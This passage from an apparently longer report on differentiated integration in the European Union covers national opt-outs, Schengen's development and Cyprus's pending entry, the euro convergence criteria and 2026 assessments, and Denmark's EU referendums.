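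No source gives a typical lifespan for all exemptions together. Most of the German ones lasted about five years, and *Ever Looser Union?* (2020), Schimmelfennig and Winzen's book on both datasets, says that most exemptions end "after a few years". But Denmark kept its defence opt-out for nearly thirty years and has had its euro opt-out since 1993.

### Taking part from outside

A state with a lasting opt-out may still contribute money and staff to the policy it has opted out of. EUDIFF-RES records such participation in the EU agencies, funds and other joint capacities set up in core state powers since the early 1990s. In *Report on patterns of variation in DI*, Jachtenfuchs, Genschel and Migliorati (2022) examined whether Denmark, Ireland, Sweden and Britain joined those of 81 such initiatives that were in fields where they had opt-outs, counting Sweden's absence from the euro as an opt-out.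 The four states took 73% of their 181 chances to join.

| State | Chances to join | Share taken |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 89 | 65% |
| Britain | 47 | 76% |
| Ireland | 38 | 89% |
| Sweden | 7 | 57% |

States with opt-outs still took part in EU measures in two ways. Sometimes the EU based a measure on a part of the treaties that no opt-out covered. For instance, it set up the European Defence Fund under internal market rules, so Denmark could take part while it still had its defence opt-out. In other cases, the state with the opt-out gave formal notice that it wished to join or made a separate agreement, as Denmark did to keep working with Europol, the EU's police agency.

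Jachtenfuchs and colleagues explain the variation by who loses when an outsider stays away. If the outsider and the participants both lose, they find a way to cooperate. If only the outsider loses, it must accept the participants' terms or stay out. If only the participants lose, they may invite the outsider and be turned down, as the euro area has been by states content to keep their own currencies.

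The 73% probably overstates how far states returned to policies they had left. In justice and policing, much early cooperation required unanimity, and Jachtenfuchs and colleagues acknowledge that the opt-outs had little effect there, because a reluctant state could veto any measure it disliked. A state that took part in such measures was therefore acting as an ordinary member, not returning to a policy it had left. The figure also gives a small training agency the same weight as a large emergency fund, and a state can join an agency for financial supervision without moving closer to giving up its currency.

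States formally outside a common policy sometimes take part in it, and states inside sometimes depart from its rules. *Insider, outsider, or both?* (Schilin and Schramm, 2025) examines cases of both. Eight states outside the euro signed the Fiscal Compact alongside the seventeen inside it, and some outsiders helped to finance the rescue loans to Ireland. When record numbers of asylum seekers arrived, eight full participants in Schengen brought back checks at their borders, and most kept them well beyond the six months that the rules allowed. None of these states changed its legal position. Schilin and Schramm argue that governments act this way when their dependence on other states, or the strength of opposition at home, differs on a particular issue from what their formal status would suggest. They chose cases in which behaviour and status diverged, so the study shows how this happens but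 not how often. It also shows that EUDIFF1 and EUDIFF2 miss both departures from common rules and participation by formal outsiders.

### Counting and weighing

According to *Charting the many paths to integration with the EU*, a summary by the EU's research information service, CORDIS, two-thirds of exemptions from treaties and legislation combined have expired, and the remaining third concerns major policy fields such as the euro. Duttle and colleagues warn that their count gives an opt-out from monetary union the same weight as an exemption from a rule on declaring types of waste. They decided not to weight exemptions by importance because doing so could introduce another bias. No published figure corrects for importance.

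As a rough calculation, suppose that an exemption still in force matters on average *w* times as much as one that has expired. Since one-third of exemptions are still in force, their share of all differentiation, weighted by importance, is *w*/(*w* + 2). This share is one-third when *w* is 1, half when *w* is 2, and 71% when *w* is 5. For legislation alone, where 45% of exemptions count as permanent, the share reaches half when *w* is just over 1.2. Some exemptions now in force will expire, which somewhat raises the values of *w* needed to reach half.

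Duration alone might justify a *w* above 2, since a thirty-year opt-out keeps a state outside for as long as six five-year exemptions. The subjects of the lasting exemptions, which include whole currencies and much of justice policy, also support a high *w*. But a lower *w* could be justified because some expired exemptions were important, such as the limits on workers from eight new member states, and because the EUDIFF-RES findings suggest that formal opt-outs separate states less than the law implies.

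Most differentiation is therefore temporary if each exemption counts equally, and for enlargement the same is true by almost any measure. It is probably not true if exemptions are weighted by importance, mainly because of the euro. Schimmelfennig and Tekin describe monetary union as the EU's main internal dividing line, and in 2023 they saw no sign that this divide would soon disappear: Denmark and Sweden could meet the entry tests but lacked public support for joining, and the Polish, Czech and Hungarian governments did not want to join.

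## Schengen, which began outside the EU and was later absorbed

Schengen began as a treaty that some member states concluded outside Community law. The whole membership later brought it into EU law and made it a condition of entry for new members. Schengen now includes 25 of the EU's 27 members and four countries outside the EU, while the euro still divides the EU's members.

### A treaty among five

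On 14 June 1985 Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to gradually abolish checks at their common borders. *The Schengen acquis integrated into the European Union* (2001), a collection by the General Secretariat of the Council, reprints the agreement (*acquis* is the EU's word for an accumulated body of rules). From 15 June, officers would normally watch private cars pass at reduced speed instead of stopping them. Drivers could put a green disc on the windscreen to declare that they were complying with the border and customs rules. The governments hoped to remove the checks altogether by 1990, after harmonising the laws behind them and moving the checks to their external borders.

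The leaders of all ten Community members discussed abolishing border formalities at a summit in June 1984. France and Germany signed their own agreement less than three weeks later, and the Benelux governments sent them a memorandum that December. The preamble to the 1985 Schengen Agreement lists these steps but gives no reason for leaving out the other five members. The usual explanation is that a Community measure needed unanimity and that Britain, above all, wanted to keep its passport checks. The Community had no procedure for a smaller group to legislate on its own, but a separate treaty needed only its signatories' consent. The five signatories eased checks for citizens of all the member states and promised to pursue the related tax and customs changes through Community law, so they did not treat the treaty as a rival to the Community.

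In June 1990 the same five signed a much longer implementing convention that allowed people to cross internal borders at any point without a check. Anyone admitted by one state could then travel on to the others, so the convention also contained compensating measures, including common standards for external border checks, a uniform short-stay visa, rules on which state handles an asylum claim, and closer police cooperation. The participants also built the Schengen Information System, a shared database of wanted people, stolen property and foreigners to be refused entry. A government could still temporarily bring back border checks if public policy or national security required it.

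After a state signed the convention, the participants' ministers, meeting as an Executive Committee, decided separately when it would take effect there. Seven countries, the founders plus Spain and Portugal, lifted their checks in March 1995, five years later than the founders had hoped. Greece had signed in 1992, but the committee was still taking decisions about its readiness in December 1998, and checks on travellers from Greece ended only in 2000.

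### Absorption and the later entrants

By 1997, when governments signed the Amsterdam Treaty, 13 of the EU's 15 members had joined Schengen. A protocol to that treaty authorised the 13 to continue their cooperation inside the EU, and from May 1999 the Council took over the Executive Committee's work. Officials then had to identify the rules the EU was absorbing and find a basis in the EU treaties for each. The General Secretariat's collection published the Executive Committee's decisions for the first time, but still left out some confidential annexes. The side treaty had let the founders start without the reluctant members, but ministers had also made rules under it for years with little public scrutiny. As Peers (2011) points out, a group of members used the same method in 2005 to negotiate the Prüm Convention on police cooperation outside EU law.

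Under the European Union's *Protocol (No 19) on the Schengen acquis*, countries that join the EU must now accept all the existing Schengen rules, including those the founders wrote for themselves. This requirement explains much of Schengen's near-universal membership among EU states. Of the 25 EU states now in Schengen, five founded it, eight chose to join during the 1990s, and twelve took on the obligation when they entered the EU from 2004 onwards.

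Most of the twelve states wanted to join Schengen, but their membership is weak evidence that it attracted them, because they could not have joined the EU without accepting it. Kölliker's theory is that reluctant states follow when a good becomes more valuable as more states share it and outsiders can be excluded. The evidence for this comes mainly from the eight states that had a choice. Austria, for example, had more to lose from staying out once its large neighbour Germany was in.

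Older passport-free arrangements helped bring some states into Schengen and keep another out. Denmark, Sweden and Finland already shared a passport union with Norway and Iceland, and they could join Schengen and keep that union only if those two countries took part as well. Ireland had a similar arrangement with Britain. It stayed out largely because Britain refused to join, and joining alone would have meant passport checks at the border with Northern Ireland.

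### Evaluation, then a vote

A new EU member must guard its external borders to Schengen standards before its citizens can travel without internal checks. Experts from the Commission and the other member states evaluate its borders, police cooperation, visa procedures, data protection and use of the shared database. The state carries out their recommendations, and the Commission reports on whether it is ready. The governments already in Schengen and the applicant's own must then agree unanimously in the Council, and none of them has to follow the evaluation.

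The Council accepted in 2011 that Bulgaria and Romania, EU members since 2007, had met the technical conditions, but the Netherlands blocked their entry, citing corruption and weak courts, which the evaluation did not cover. In December 2022 the participants admitted Croatia, which had joined the EU six years after the other two. Austria vetoed Bulgaria and Romania because of the number of asylum seekers reaching it through the Balkans. The Netherlands by then objected only to Bulgaria.

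Austria dropped its objections in stages. Checks at airports and seaports ended in March 2024, and those at land borders in January 2025, after the governments had agreed on extra measures, including joint patrols on Bulgaria's border with Turkey. Bulgaria and Romania had waited more than thirteen years since passing the evaluation. A participant might reasonably consider corruption before relying on another state's border guards, and the evaluation may have been too narrow. But because no text limited what a government could object to, the applicants could not know what else they had to do. The delay also harmed the objecting governments much less than it harmed Bulgarian and Romanian lorry drivers.

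### Cyprus at the end of 2026

Cyprus is the only EU member obliged to join Schengen that is still outside it. It has had this obligation since 2004 and, according to UNN's *Schengen set to expand* (2026), declared itself ready for evaluation in May 2019. According to the Commission, as reported in dpa-AFX's *Cyprus Is Ready To Fully Integrate Into The Schengen Area*, Cyprus has since strengthened border surveillance, aligned its visa rules and, in July 2023, connected to the shared database. It has carried out 120 recommendations, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană anunță că Ciprul poate adera la spațiul Schengen* (2026).

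Government sources claimed that Cyprus was ready to join Schengen before the work was finished. *EU backs Cyprus Schengen accession in new report* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the sources said in May 2026 that Cyprus had "ticked all the boxes" by the end of 2025. In October, the deputy migration minister still expected to complete six outstanding actions in the following weeks.

The Commission declared Cyprus ready to join Schengen on 1 December 2026. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus and Schengen* (2026) explains that all 25 EU participants, now including Bulgaria and Romania, must still agree. The Greek and Cypriot governments are aiming for 1 July 2027, but Germany has expressed reservations and other members have asked for more time.

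The main difficulty with Cyprus joining Schengen is the Green Line, the ceasefire line that has divided the island since 1974. Cyprus does not regard it as an international border and will not run the EU's digital entry and exit system at the line's nine crossing points. A visitor from outside the EU could therefore enter through the government-controlled south and leave through the north with no record of departure. The Commission proposes treating the existing checks on the line as equivalent to Schengen standards, with special provisions for onward travel to other Schengen countries, and evaluating Cyprus again within a year of entry. These arrangements are a small case of differentiation, since candidates must accept the Schengen rules in full but those rules do not quite fit a divided island.

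### Ireland, Britain and Denmark

The Schengen protocol let Ireland and Britain ask to join some of the rules while keeping their own border checks. Both joined much of the police cooperation, and Britain lost the right to opt in when it left the EU. Ireland connected to the shared database in 2021, but in May 2026 the Commission still regarded the application of Schengen rules there as incomplete.

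Denmark takes part in Schengen, but its legal position is unusual. Because of its wider exemption from EU justice policy, it has no role in adopting most new Schengen measures and has six months to decide whether to apply each one. If it applies a measure, the EU treats its obligation as one under international law. If it refused an important measure, the other participants could reconsider its place in Schengen.

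In 2004 Britain tried to join two new measures. One set up Frontex, the EU's border agency, and the other required a facial image and fingerprints in passports. The Council adopted both without Britain, arguing that they developed parts of Schengen that Britain had not joined. Britain sued, in cases C-77/05 and C-137/05.

The dispute concerned Articles 4 and 5 of the protocol. Under Article 4, Ireland or Britain could ask to join existing rules, but every participant had to agree. Article 5 covered new measures building on those rules and referred to states notifying the Council that they wished to take part. In the passport case, *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 18 December 2007* (2007), Britain argued that the articles were independent, so its notification was enough. As a fallback, it argued that an outsider could join measures merely related to Schengen, rather than integral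 to it, without endangering the system. Ireland and Slovakia supported Britain and saw no evidence of a threat to the existing rules. The Council replied that, on Britain's reading, a state refused permission under Article 4 could then take part through Article 5.

The Court of Justice (2007) ruled for the Council in both cases. It reasoned that a measure building on existing rules must be consistent with them, so a state can help adopt it only after accepting those rules. The ruling did not depend on whether British participation would have caused harm. This approach firmly protects participants from a state that wants only the convenient parts of a system, but it can also exclude useful cooperation. More secure British passports, for example, would have helped border guards in every Schengen country.

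The Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009, allowed Ireland or Britain to stay out of a new measure developing a part of Schengen it had already joined. The Council could then end that country's participation in the related older rules by qualified majority, but only as far as necessary to keep the system workable. Before the treaty, Britain's decision to join an area of Schengen had irrevocably committed it to later measures in that area.

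### Rules without a vote

Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein have abolished their internal border checks and apply the Schengen rules, but they cannot vote on them. Their governments discuss proposals with the EU's members in a Mixed Committee. Sweden, for example, addressed its April notice extending border checks, *Prolongation of the temporary reintroduction of border controls* (2026), to both that committee and a Council working party. The four also contribute to the costs. In 1997, years before Norway or Iceland had lifted its checks, the participants settled what the two countries would pay towards the shared database.

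An associated country may reject a new rule, but its agreement then normally ends unless the two sides find a solution in time. Swiss voters faced that risk in a 2022 referendum on larger contributions to Frontex and approved them by a wide margin.

| Position in late 2026 | Internal border checks abolished | Basis of obligations | Vote on new Schengen rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other EU participants | Yes | EU law | Yes |
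| Denmark | Yes | International law for most newer measures | No, for most measures |
| Cyprus | Awaiting a Council decision | EU law | Yes |
| Ireland | No | EU law, for the parts it has joined | Only on those parts |
| Norway, Iceland, Switzerland, Liechtenstein | Yes | Association agreements | No |

### The return of border checks

Checks at internal Schengen borders are legally abolished, but several governments have brought them back. According to the European Commission, a government facing a foreseeable threat may check travellers for six months at a time, up to two years in total. In a major exceptional situation, it may add two further six-month periods, for a maximum of three years. The government decides whether to introduce checks, while the Commission monitors the decision and must in some cases give an opinion on whether the checks are necessary and proportionate.

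On 4 November 2026, eight of the 29 Schengen countries had such checks, according to UA.News' *Border checks will continue in 2027 in the seven Schengen countries* (2026): Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland and Sweden. Seven had announced that their checks would continue into 2027. Germany, Austria, Sweden and Denmark introduced theirs between September 2015 and January 2016 and have extended them far beyond any of the limits by notifying one period after another, citing continuing or new threats.

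One government's border checks can prompt another government to introduce its own. In August 2026 Italy began checking arrivals from Spain after events in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. A week later Spain responded with checks on flights and ships from Italy, the 500th entry in the Commission's list, *Member States’ notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026). Both countries had dropped these checks by November.

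The Commission has had limited success in reversing the trend. In June 2026 it issued opinions on nine countries' border checks. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes Schengen nations to phase out border checks despite security concerns*, it accepted that the countries' security concerns were genuine but urged them to phase the checks out. Germany refused within two days, as Euronews' *Germany rejects EU request to scrap 'necessary' internal border controls* (2026) reported. Denmark, Norway and Sweden later announced another six months of checks.

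The Netherlands ended its border checks on 30 September. IamExpat's *The Netherlands ends border controls but checks continue in 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly 22 months Dutch officers had checked about 182,700 people at land borders and refused entry to 650 people overall, well under 1%. Those figures do not count people whom the checks deterred. The Dutch government then expanded its mobile checks within 20 kilometres of the border, raising the limit on the same road from 90 to 120 hours a month. The Netherlands is therefore no longer listed among the countries with border checks, although officers may still stop drivers arriving from Germany.

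Formal membership in Schengen has become a poor measure of how freely people can cross a border. It better reflects commitment to the rest of the system, because the eight countries with border checks still apply the common visa rules, share the database and guard the external border for one another. The checks also vary widely. Germany checks all nine of its land borders, while Norway checks only ports with ferries to other Schengen countries. The share of crossings at which officers stop people would therefore be more informative than a count of states with checks.

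Participants also apply much stricter standards to applicants than to each other. Cyprus had to carry out 120 recommendations and still needs 25 votes, whereas a government already inside can restore checks by notifying the others. So Germany can delay Cyprus's entry while checking travellers at its own land borders. Participants have some reason to be strict with applicants, because they have little leverage over a state once it has joined. Even so, no country has left Schengen because of the checks, and Cyprus still wants to join.

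## The euro and its entry criteria

Entry to the euro depends on the convergence criteria, a set of written tests, most of them numerical, that date from the Maastricht Treaty. Governments decide by majority whether a state has passed, whereas any government inside Schengen can block an applicant for a reason of its own choosing. Euro members need some assurance about newcomers because they share one interest rate, set by the European Central Bank (ECB). If prices in one member rise much faster than in the others, that rate is too low for it. A member that cannot pay its debts can also make lenders wary of its neighbours.

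### The tests

The inflation test compares a candidate with the three EU states with the lowest inflation, whether or not they use the euro. The candidate's average inflation over a year may be at most 1.5 percentage points above the average of those three. According to the ECB (2026), the three for the year to May 2026 were Cyprus (0.9%), France (1.2%) and Denmark (1.6%). Their average was 1.23%, so the limit was 2.73%, which the ECB rounds to 2.7%.

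This limit can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the candidate. In 2016, when prices were falling in several countries, it was 0.7%. Sweden failed with inflation of 0.9%, although the ECB was then aiming for a rate just under 2%. The assessors can exclude an "outlier", a state whose inflation is far below the euro average because of exceptional factors, but the ECB's *Convergence Report* (2026) makes clear that they identify outliers by judgement. They excluded no states in 2026. If they had excluded Cyprus, the state replacing it in the calculation would have had inflation of at least 1.6%, and the limit would have been about 3% or higher. Poland, which failed with 2.9%, would probably have passed.

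The test of public finances has two limits, an annual deficit of 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) and a total debt of 60% of GDP. But a state fails the test only if the Council has decided that it has an "excessive deficit". The Council can tolerate a deficit slightly above 3% if the cause is exceptional and temporary, and a debt above 60% if it is "sufficiently diminishing" towards the limit. Under rules adopted in 2024, a state meets the debt condition by keeping to a spending path that the Council has set for it.

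The interest rate on a candidate's long-term government bonds must also be no more than 2 percentage points above the average in the same three low-inflation states, which in 2026 meant a limit of 5.1%. This partly tests investors' expectations, because they charge a government less interest if they think it will soon adopt the euro. Hungary's rate fell from 7.1% in March 2026 to 5.7% in May, and the European Commission's *Convergence Report 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to the April election, which a more pro-European party won.

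The candidate's currency must then spend at least two years in the exchange rate mechanism, ERM II, without severe tensions. In ERM II a currency has an agreed central rate against the euro and can normally move up to 15% either side of it. The government may not devalue on its own initiative during those two years. A state enters ERM II only if it asks to, and the treaty sets no deadline for asking. The euro members, the ECB and any other participants must agree to its entry.

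Finally, national law must make the central bank independent, forbid it from financing the government, and allow it to join the Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the central banks of the euro states. A candidate has to pass all the tests at once, based on actual data rather than forecasts. The assessors also judge whether its results will last.

### Who decides, and the results of 2026

The Commission and the ECB each assess the candidates at least every two years, or sooner if a candidate requests it. If the Commission proposes admission, the Parliament gives an opinion and the heads of government discuss the case. The Council then decides by qualified majority, after a recommendation from a qualified majority of the euro members. Fixing the conversion rate between the old currency and the euro requires unanimity among those members and the newcomer. In principle, one government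 could use this requirement to obstruct a state's entry, but only after the Council had found that state ready.

In June 2026 the two institutions assessed five states and found none ready. The deficits and debts below are for 2025, as shares of GDP.

| State | Inflation (limit 2.7%) | Public finances | Long-term interest (limit 5.1%) | In ERM II | Law compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 1.9%, passed | Deficit 2.1%, debt 44.3%, passed | 4.5%, passed | No | No |
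| Hungary | 3.3%, failed | Deficit 4.7%, debt 74.6%, failed | 6.7%, failed | No | No |
| Poland | 2.9%, failed | Deficit 7.3%, debt 59.7%, failed | 5.4%, failed | No | No |
| Romania | 8.4%, failed | Deficit 7.9%, debt 59.3%, failed | 6.7%, failed | No | No |
| Sweden | 2.2%, passed | Deficit 1.3%, debt 35.1%, passed | 2.6%, passed | No | No |

States can move further from qualifying for the euro over time. Poland now meets none of the entry criteria, but in an earlier Commission assessment reproduced by EUbusiness, it met those on public finances and interest rates. Its governments were not trying to join, so they had little reason to keep meeting them.

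### Three ways of being outside

Because Denmark has a legal exemption, the Commission and the ECB do not assess it unless it asks. It still keeps its currency in ERM II, within a much narrower band than the rules require, so its central bank largely follows the ECB's interest rates without having a vote on them. Denmark's inflation rate was also one of the three used to calculate the 2026 inflation limit for other states.

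Sweden has no such exemption. Like Romania, it has what the treaty calls a derogation, a temporary release from the euro that ends when a state meets the entry criteria. According to the ECB, states with a derogation must strive to meet all the criteria, and Sweden has been obliged since June 1998 to adapt its central bank law. In a referendum in September 2003, 55.9% of voters rejected the euro and 42.0% supported it. No Swedish government has since applied to enter ERM II, and the Commission has never taken Sweden to court over this. The other members probably see little to gain from forcing a currency on an unwilling public, and Sweden's sound finances do them no harm.

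On 4 December 2026, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson reopened the question of whether Sweden should adopt the euro. His new government will appoint a commission to examine the advantages and disadvantages of joining, Xinhua's *Sweden to study whether to adopt euro* (2026) reports. He announced neither a referendum nor a date for the commission's findings, according to Libnanews' *Suède : le nouveau gouvernement de Kristersson rouvre le débat sur l'euro*. His coalition holds 136 seats, 39 short of a majority, as ERR's *Kristersson* notes, and will need the Sweden Democrats, who oppose the euro, to pass some laws. The Sweden Democrats had nevertheless agreed with the Liberals, who are now in the coalition, to hold a referendum in 2030, according to XYZ's *Szwecja*. If Sweden waited for that vote before entering ERM II, it could not meet the two-year condition until 2032.

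Surveys by Statistics Sweden, the national statistics office, show that support for the euro fell from 32% in 2025 to 28.7% in May 2026, while opposition rose from 49% to 52.1%. XYZ links support to a weak krona, which makes foreign holidays and imports more expensive. The krona was 7% stronger in May 2026 than two years earlier, which fits that explanation, though two surveys are not enough to establish it.

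Hungary, Poland and Romania are outside the euro because they fail the economic tests, though their governments' wishes also matter. Czechia is less like Romania than its legal status suggests, because it passes the same three economic tests as Sweden and, like Sweden, has kept its currency out of ERM II.

### Bulgaria's entry and Hungary's plan

Bulgaria became the twenty-first euro member on 1 January 2026, nineteen years after it joined the EU. It had tied its currency, the lev, to the German mark in 1997 and later to the euro, and it entered ERM II in July 2020. In June 2024 it still failed the inflation test, as the headline of Agence Europe's *On route to euro area, Bulgaria still stumbling over convergence criterion* indicates. According to KBC's *EU and ECB give Bulgaria a good to go for EMU*, the government requested a special assessment in February 2025 instead of waiting for the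 next regular one, when new figures suggested that Bulgaria could pass.

Bulgaria's inflation over the year to April 2025 was 2.7%, against a limit of 2.8%. In June the European Commission's *Bulgaria meets criteria to join the euro area on 1 January 2026* (2025) confirmed that the country had met every criterion, and the Council approved its entry in July. A state that can choose when to be assessed has a better chance of passing a test based on one year's figures, which is one reason the assessors also consider whether low inflation will last.

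Bulgaria gave up less control over monetary policy by joining the euro than Sweden would. Its exchange rate was already fixed to the euro, so it had to accept the ECB's interest rates, and joining gave its central bank governor a vote on them. Denmark could gain a vote in the same way but has chosen not to join.

Hungary's new government also wants to adopt the euro. In June 2026 Prime Minister Péter Magyar said that Hungary could meet the criteria by around 2030 and that the debt criterion would be the hardest to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Hungary aims to meet euro entry conditions by around 2030*. He did not give this as an entry date, and described adoption as a separate political decision that the government should discuss with the public, according to Mediafax's *Ungaria se pregătește pentru trecerea la euro*. In an October programme, the finance ministry repeated the 2030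 aim and promised a deficit below 3%, according to Gaál's (2026) *Hungary Sets 2030 Euro Readiness Goal in Growth and Deficit Plan*. In mid-November officials were still working on a timetable that they could keep, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Hungary Seeks Credible Euro Adoption Timetable* (2026).

Hungary could meet every test in 2030, but doing so would be difficult. It would have to enter ERM II by 2028 and cut a deficit that the European Commission forecast at 6.2% of GDP for 2026 and that Magyar thought could reach 6.8%. Debt need not fall to 60% of GDP, but it has to be falling, and the Commission expects it to rise to 76.8% in 2027.

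### Where the tests failed

Greece missed the first round of entry and joined in 2001. The Council based its decision on a reported 1999 deficit of 1.6% of GDP. After a change of government in 2004, a review with Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, raised the 1999 figure to 3.4%, above the limit. Greece had left out much of its spending on military equipment and overstated the surpluses of its social security funds. Costas Simitis, prime minister when Greece joined, objected that his successors had retroactively changed how arms purchases were recorded. That change explains part of the revision. But Greek figures remained unreliable, and in October 2009 another new government announced that the year's deficit would be above 12%, more than three times the official forecast. Eurostat did not gain stronger powers to audit national accounts until 2010.

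Other states had met the limit with transactions that were legal but improved their finances very little. In 1997 the French government received a large payment from France Télécom and in return took over the company's future pension costs. The payment reduced that year's deficit by almost half a percent of GDP, to 3.0%.

Governments were also lenient about debt at the start. Of the eleven founding members of the euro, only France, Finland and Luxembourg had debts below 60% of GDP in 1997. Belgium and Italy had debts of about 122%. Belgium's had fallen by some 13 points in four years, but Italy's had fallen by little more than 3 points in three years. Italy would have needed over fifty years to reach 60% at that pace, which is hard to call satisfactory. Italy and Finland had also spent less than two years in the exchange rate mechanism when the Council admitted them in May 1998.

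The Council had political reasons to be lenient with Italy and Belgium. Both were founding members of the Community, and Belgium already shared a monetary union with Luxembourg, which easily met the debt limit. Lithuania had no such advantages when it applied in 2006. Its inflation was 2.7% against a limit of 2.6%, and the Commission and the ECB turned it down. Two of the three states whose inflation rates determined that limit, Sweden and Poland, did not use the euro. Lithuania joined in 2015.

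Once a state has adopted the euro, the others cannot make it pass the entry tests again, and the treaties provide no way to expel it from the currency. The deficit and debt limits still apply, and the Council can fine a euro member that ignores its instructions, but it has never fined one for an excessive deficit. In November 2003 it suspended the procedures against France and Germany, and in 2016 it set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero. Ten member states were in an excessive deficit procedure in June 2026, and seven of them already used the euro. France was one of the seven, and it helped to set the entry limits for inflation and interest rates although it would have failed the test of public finances.

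Better enforcement would not have prevented every crisis, because the entry tests did not measure some of the main dangers. In 2007 Ireland and Spain had budget surpluses and debts well below 60% of GDP. Both also had property booms financed by their banks, and when the booms collapsed, both needed rescue loans. The assessors now also examine private debt, house prices and the quality of institutions. The ECB acknowledges that passing the numerical tests at one moment does not guarantee smooth membership. The additional factors have no fixed limits, so they give the assessors more room for judgement.

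### Lending, clearing and bank supervision

Greece's problems also led to disputes with states that had never adopted the euro. In July 2015 Greece had to repay the ECB several billion euros within days, but its new rescue programme was not ready and the euro members' own rescue fund could not lend in time. The Commission proposed a short-term loan from an older fund, the European Financial Stabilisation Mechanism, which borrows against the budget of the whole EU. If Greece had defaulted on the loan, Britain and the other non-euro states would have had to cover part of the loss.

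Britain objected that EU leaders had agreed in December 2010 not to use this kind of lending for euro rescues again. But that agreement was only political, and the fund's rules let the Council approve a loan by qualified majority. On 17 July the Council approved €7.16 billion for up to three months. To satisfy the non-euro states, the euro members secured those states' share of the risk with profits that euro-area central banks had made on Greek bonds. Greece repaid the loan in August. That month the Council changed the fund's rules to make similar protection for non-euro states a legal requirement for any future loan to a euro member.

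Britain had already sued the ECB over the clearing of trades in euros. When two banks trade, a clearing house can stand between them and guarantee that each gets paid if the other fails. Much of the clearing of trades in euros took place in London. In 2011 the ECB published a policy that clearing houses with large euro business should be located in the euro area. It feared that a failing clearing house under British supervision might suddenly need euros, which only the Eurosystem could create. Britain regarded the policy as discrimination against a member state within the EU's common market. Sweden supported Britain in the case, while France and Spain supported the ECB.

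In March 2015 the EU's General Court, the court below the Court of Justice, annulled the ECB's location requirement in case T-496/11. It held that the ECB had powers over payment systems but not over securities clearing. It did not rule on discrimination, which left open whether EU lawmakers could impose the same requirement. Britain and the ECB then agreed to share information and to make emergency euros available to London's clearing houses, which addressed much of the practical risk without moving any clearing out of London. Britain lost its protection as a member when it left the EU. Since June 2025, EU law has required many firms in the EU to keep an active account at a clearing house inside the EU for some euro trades, although they may still use London too.

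The ECB has supervised banks across the euro area since November 2014, the largest ones directly, as part of the EU's banking union. Euro members must take part, and other EU states can join through "close cooperation". The ECB first examines the country's main banks, and the national supervisor undertakes to follow the ECB's instructions. The state gains a vote on the board that prepares supervisory decisions but has no seat on the ECB's Governing Council, which formally adopts them. It can ask to leave after three years, or at once if it rejects a particular decision.

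Only Bulgaria and Croatia have entered close cooperation, both in October 2020 and both on their way to the euro. Two years earlier, the euro members had asked Bulgaria to enter close cooperation at the same time as ERM II and said they would expect the same of later applicants. This added a condition for joining ERM II that is not in the treaty. The condition was a reasonable response to the banking crises in Ireland and Spain, though none of the founding members had faced it. Croatia adopted the euro in 2023 and Bulgaria in 2026, which left no state in close cooperation. Denmark and Sweden have both considered joining but stayed out. Their large banks might benefit from common supervision, but their governments would have to accept decisions from a council on which they have no vote.

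## Danish and British opt-outs

Denmark and Britain both obtained lasting exemptions from EU policy in several fields. Denmark has since given up one of its exemptions and is still a member, but Britain left in 2020. Opponents of opt-outs cite Brexit as evidence that exemptions lead to exit, while Denmark's history suggests that they can keep a reluctant state in the EU.

### Five Danish referendums

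On 2 June 1992, 50.7% of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty. Denmark could therefore block it, but the other eleven governments refused to reopen the text. In October, seven of the eight parties in the Danish parliament agreed on a list of exemptions that would allow them to support the treaty. They included the Socialist People's Party, which had campaigned against the treaty in the June referendum.

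The other governments accepted four exemptions at a summit in Edinburgh that December. Denmark would not adopt the single currency, take part in EU decisions with defence implications, or accept justice and policing laws that could bind it without its consent. EU citizenship, which the treaty created, would not replace Danish citizenship. In return, Denmark promised not to stop the others from cooperating more closely on defence. The leaders put these terms in a separate decision that left the treaty unchanged, so states that had already ratified it did not have to do so again.

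| Year | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Ratify the Maastricht Treaty | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| 1993 | Ratify it with the Edinburgh exemptions | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| 2000 | Adopt the euro | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| 2015 | Replace the justice exemption with case-by-case participation | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| 2022 | End the defence exemption | 66.9% | 33.1% |

Danish voters decide whether these exemptions end. The constitution requires either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a referendum to transfer powers to an international body, and governments have promised to hold a referendum before giving up an exemption.

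In 2015 the government proposed that Denmark choose whether to join each justice measure, as Britain and Ireland did. It planned to join 22 existing measures and stay out of the common asylum and immigration rules. Parties holding more than 60% of the seats in parliament supported the proposal. Opponents included the left-wing Red-Green Alliance and the right-wing Danish People's Party, which had won 21% of the vote that June, according to openDemocracy's *Vote of no confidence*. *Straight, No Chaser* (Gadd, 2015) points out that events, above all the refugee crisis, overtook what might have been an uncontroversial technical question.

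Hagemann (2015), in *The ‘No’ in Denmark’s EU referendum poses a dilemma*, attributes the proposal's defeat largely to a lack of trust in the political system. The proposal's design supports this explanation, because approval would have let parliament join further measures without another referendum. Someone who wanted police cooperation but distrusted politicians therefore had a reason to vote no.

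The defence exemption ended in very different circumstances. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the government called a referendum for 1 June and promised to raise military spending to NATO's target of 2% of GDP, as ECFR's *Denmark’s Zeitenwende* recounts. The practical change was modest. Danish officials could now stay in the room when EU colleagues discussed defence, and Danish forces could join EU missions, according to TRT World's *Denmark says 'yes' to joining EU joint defence policy*. Morten Messerschmidt, who led the Danish People's Party, blamed the war for the result. He was probably right that the war was important, so the vote is weak evidence that Danes had gradually become more willing to give up exemptions in general.

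### Working around the justice exemption

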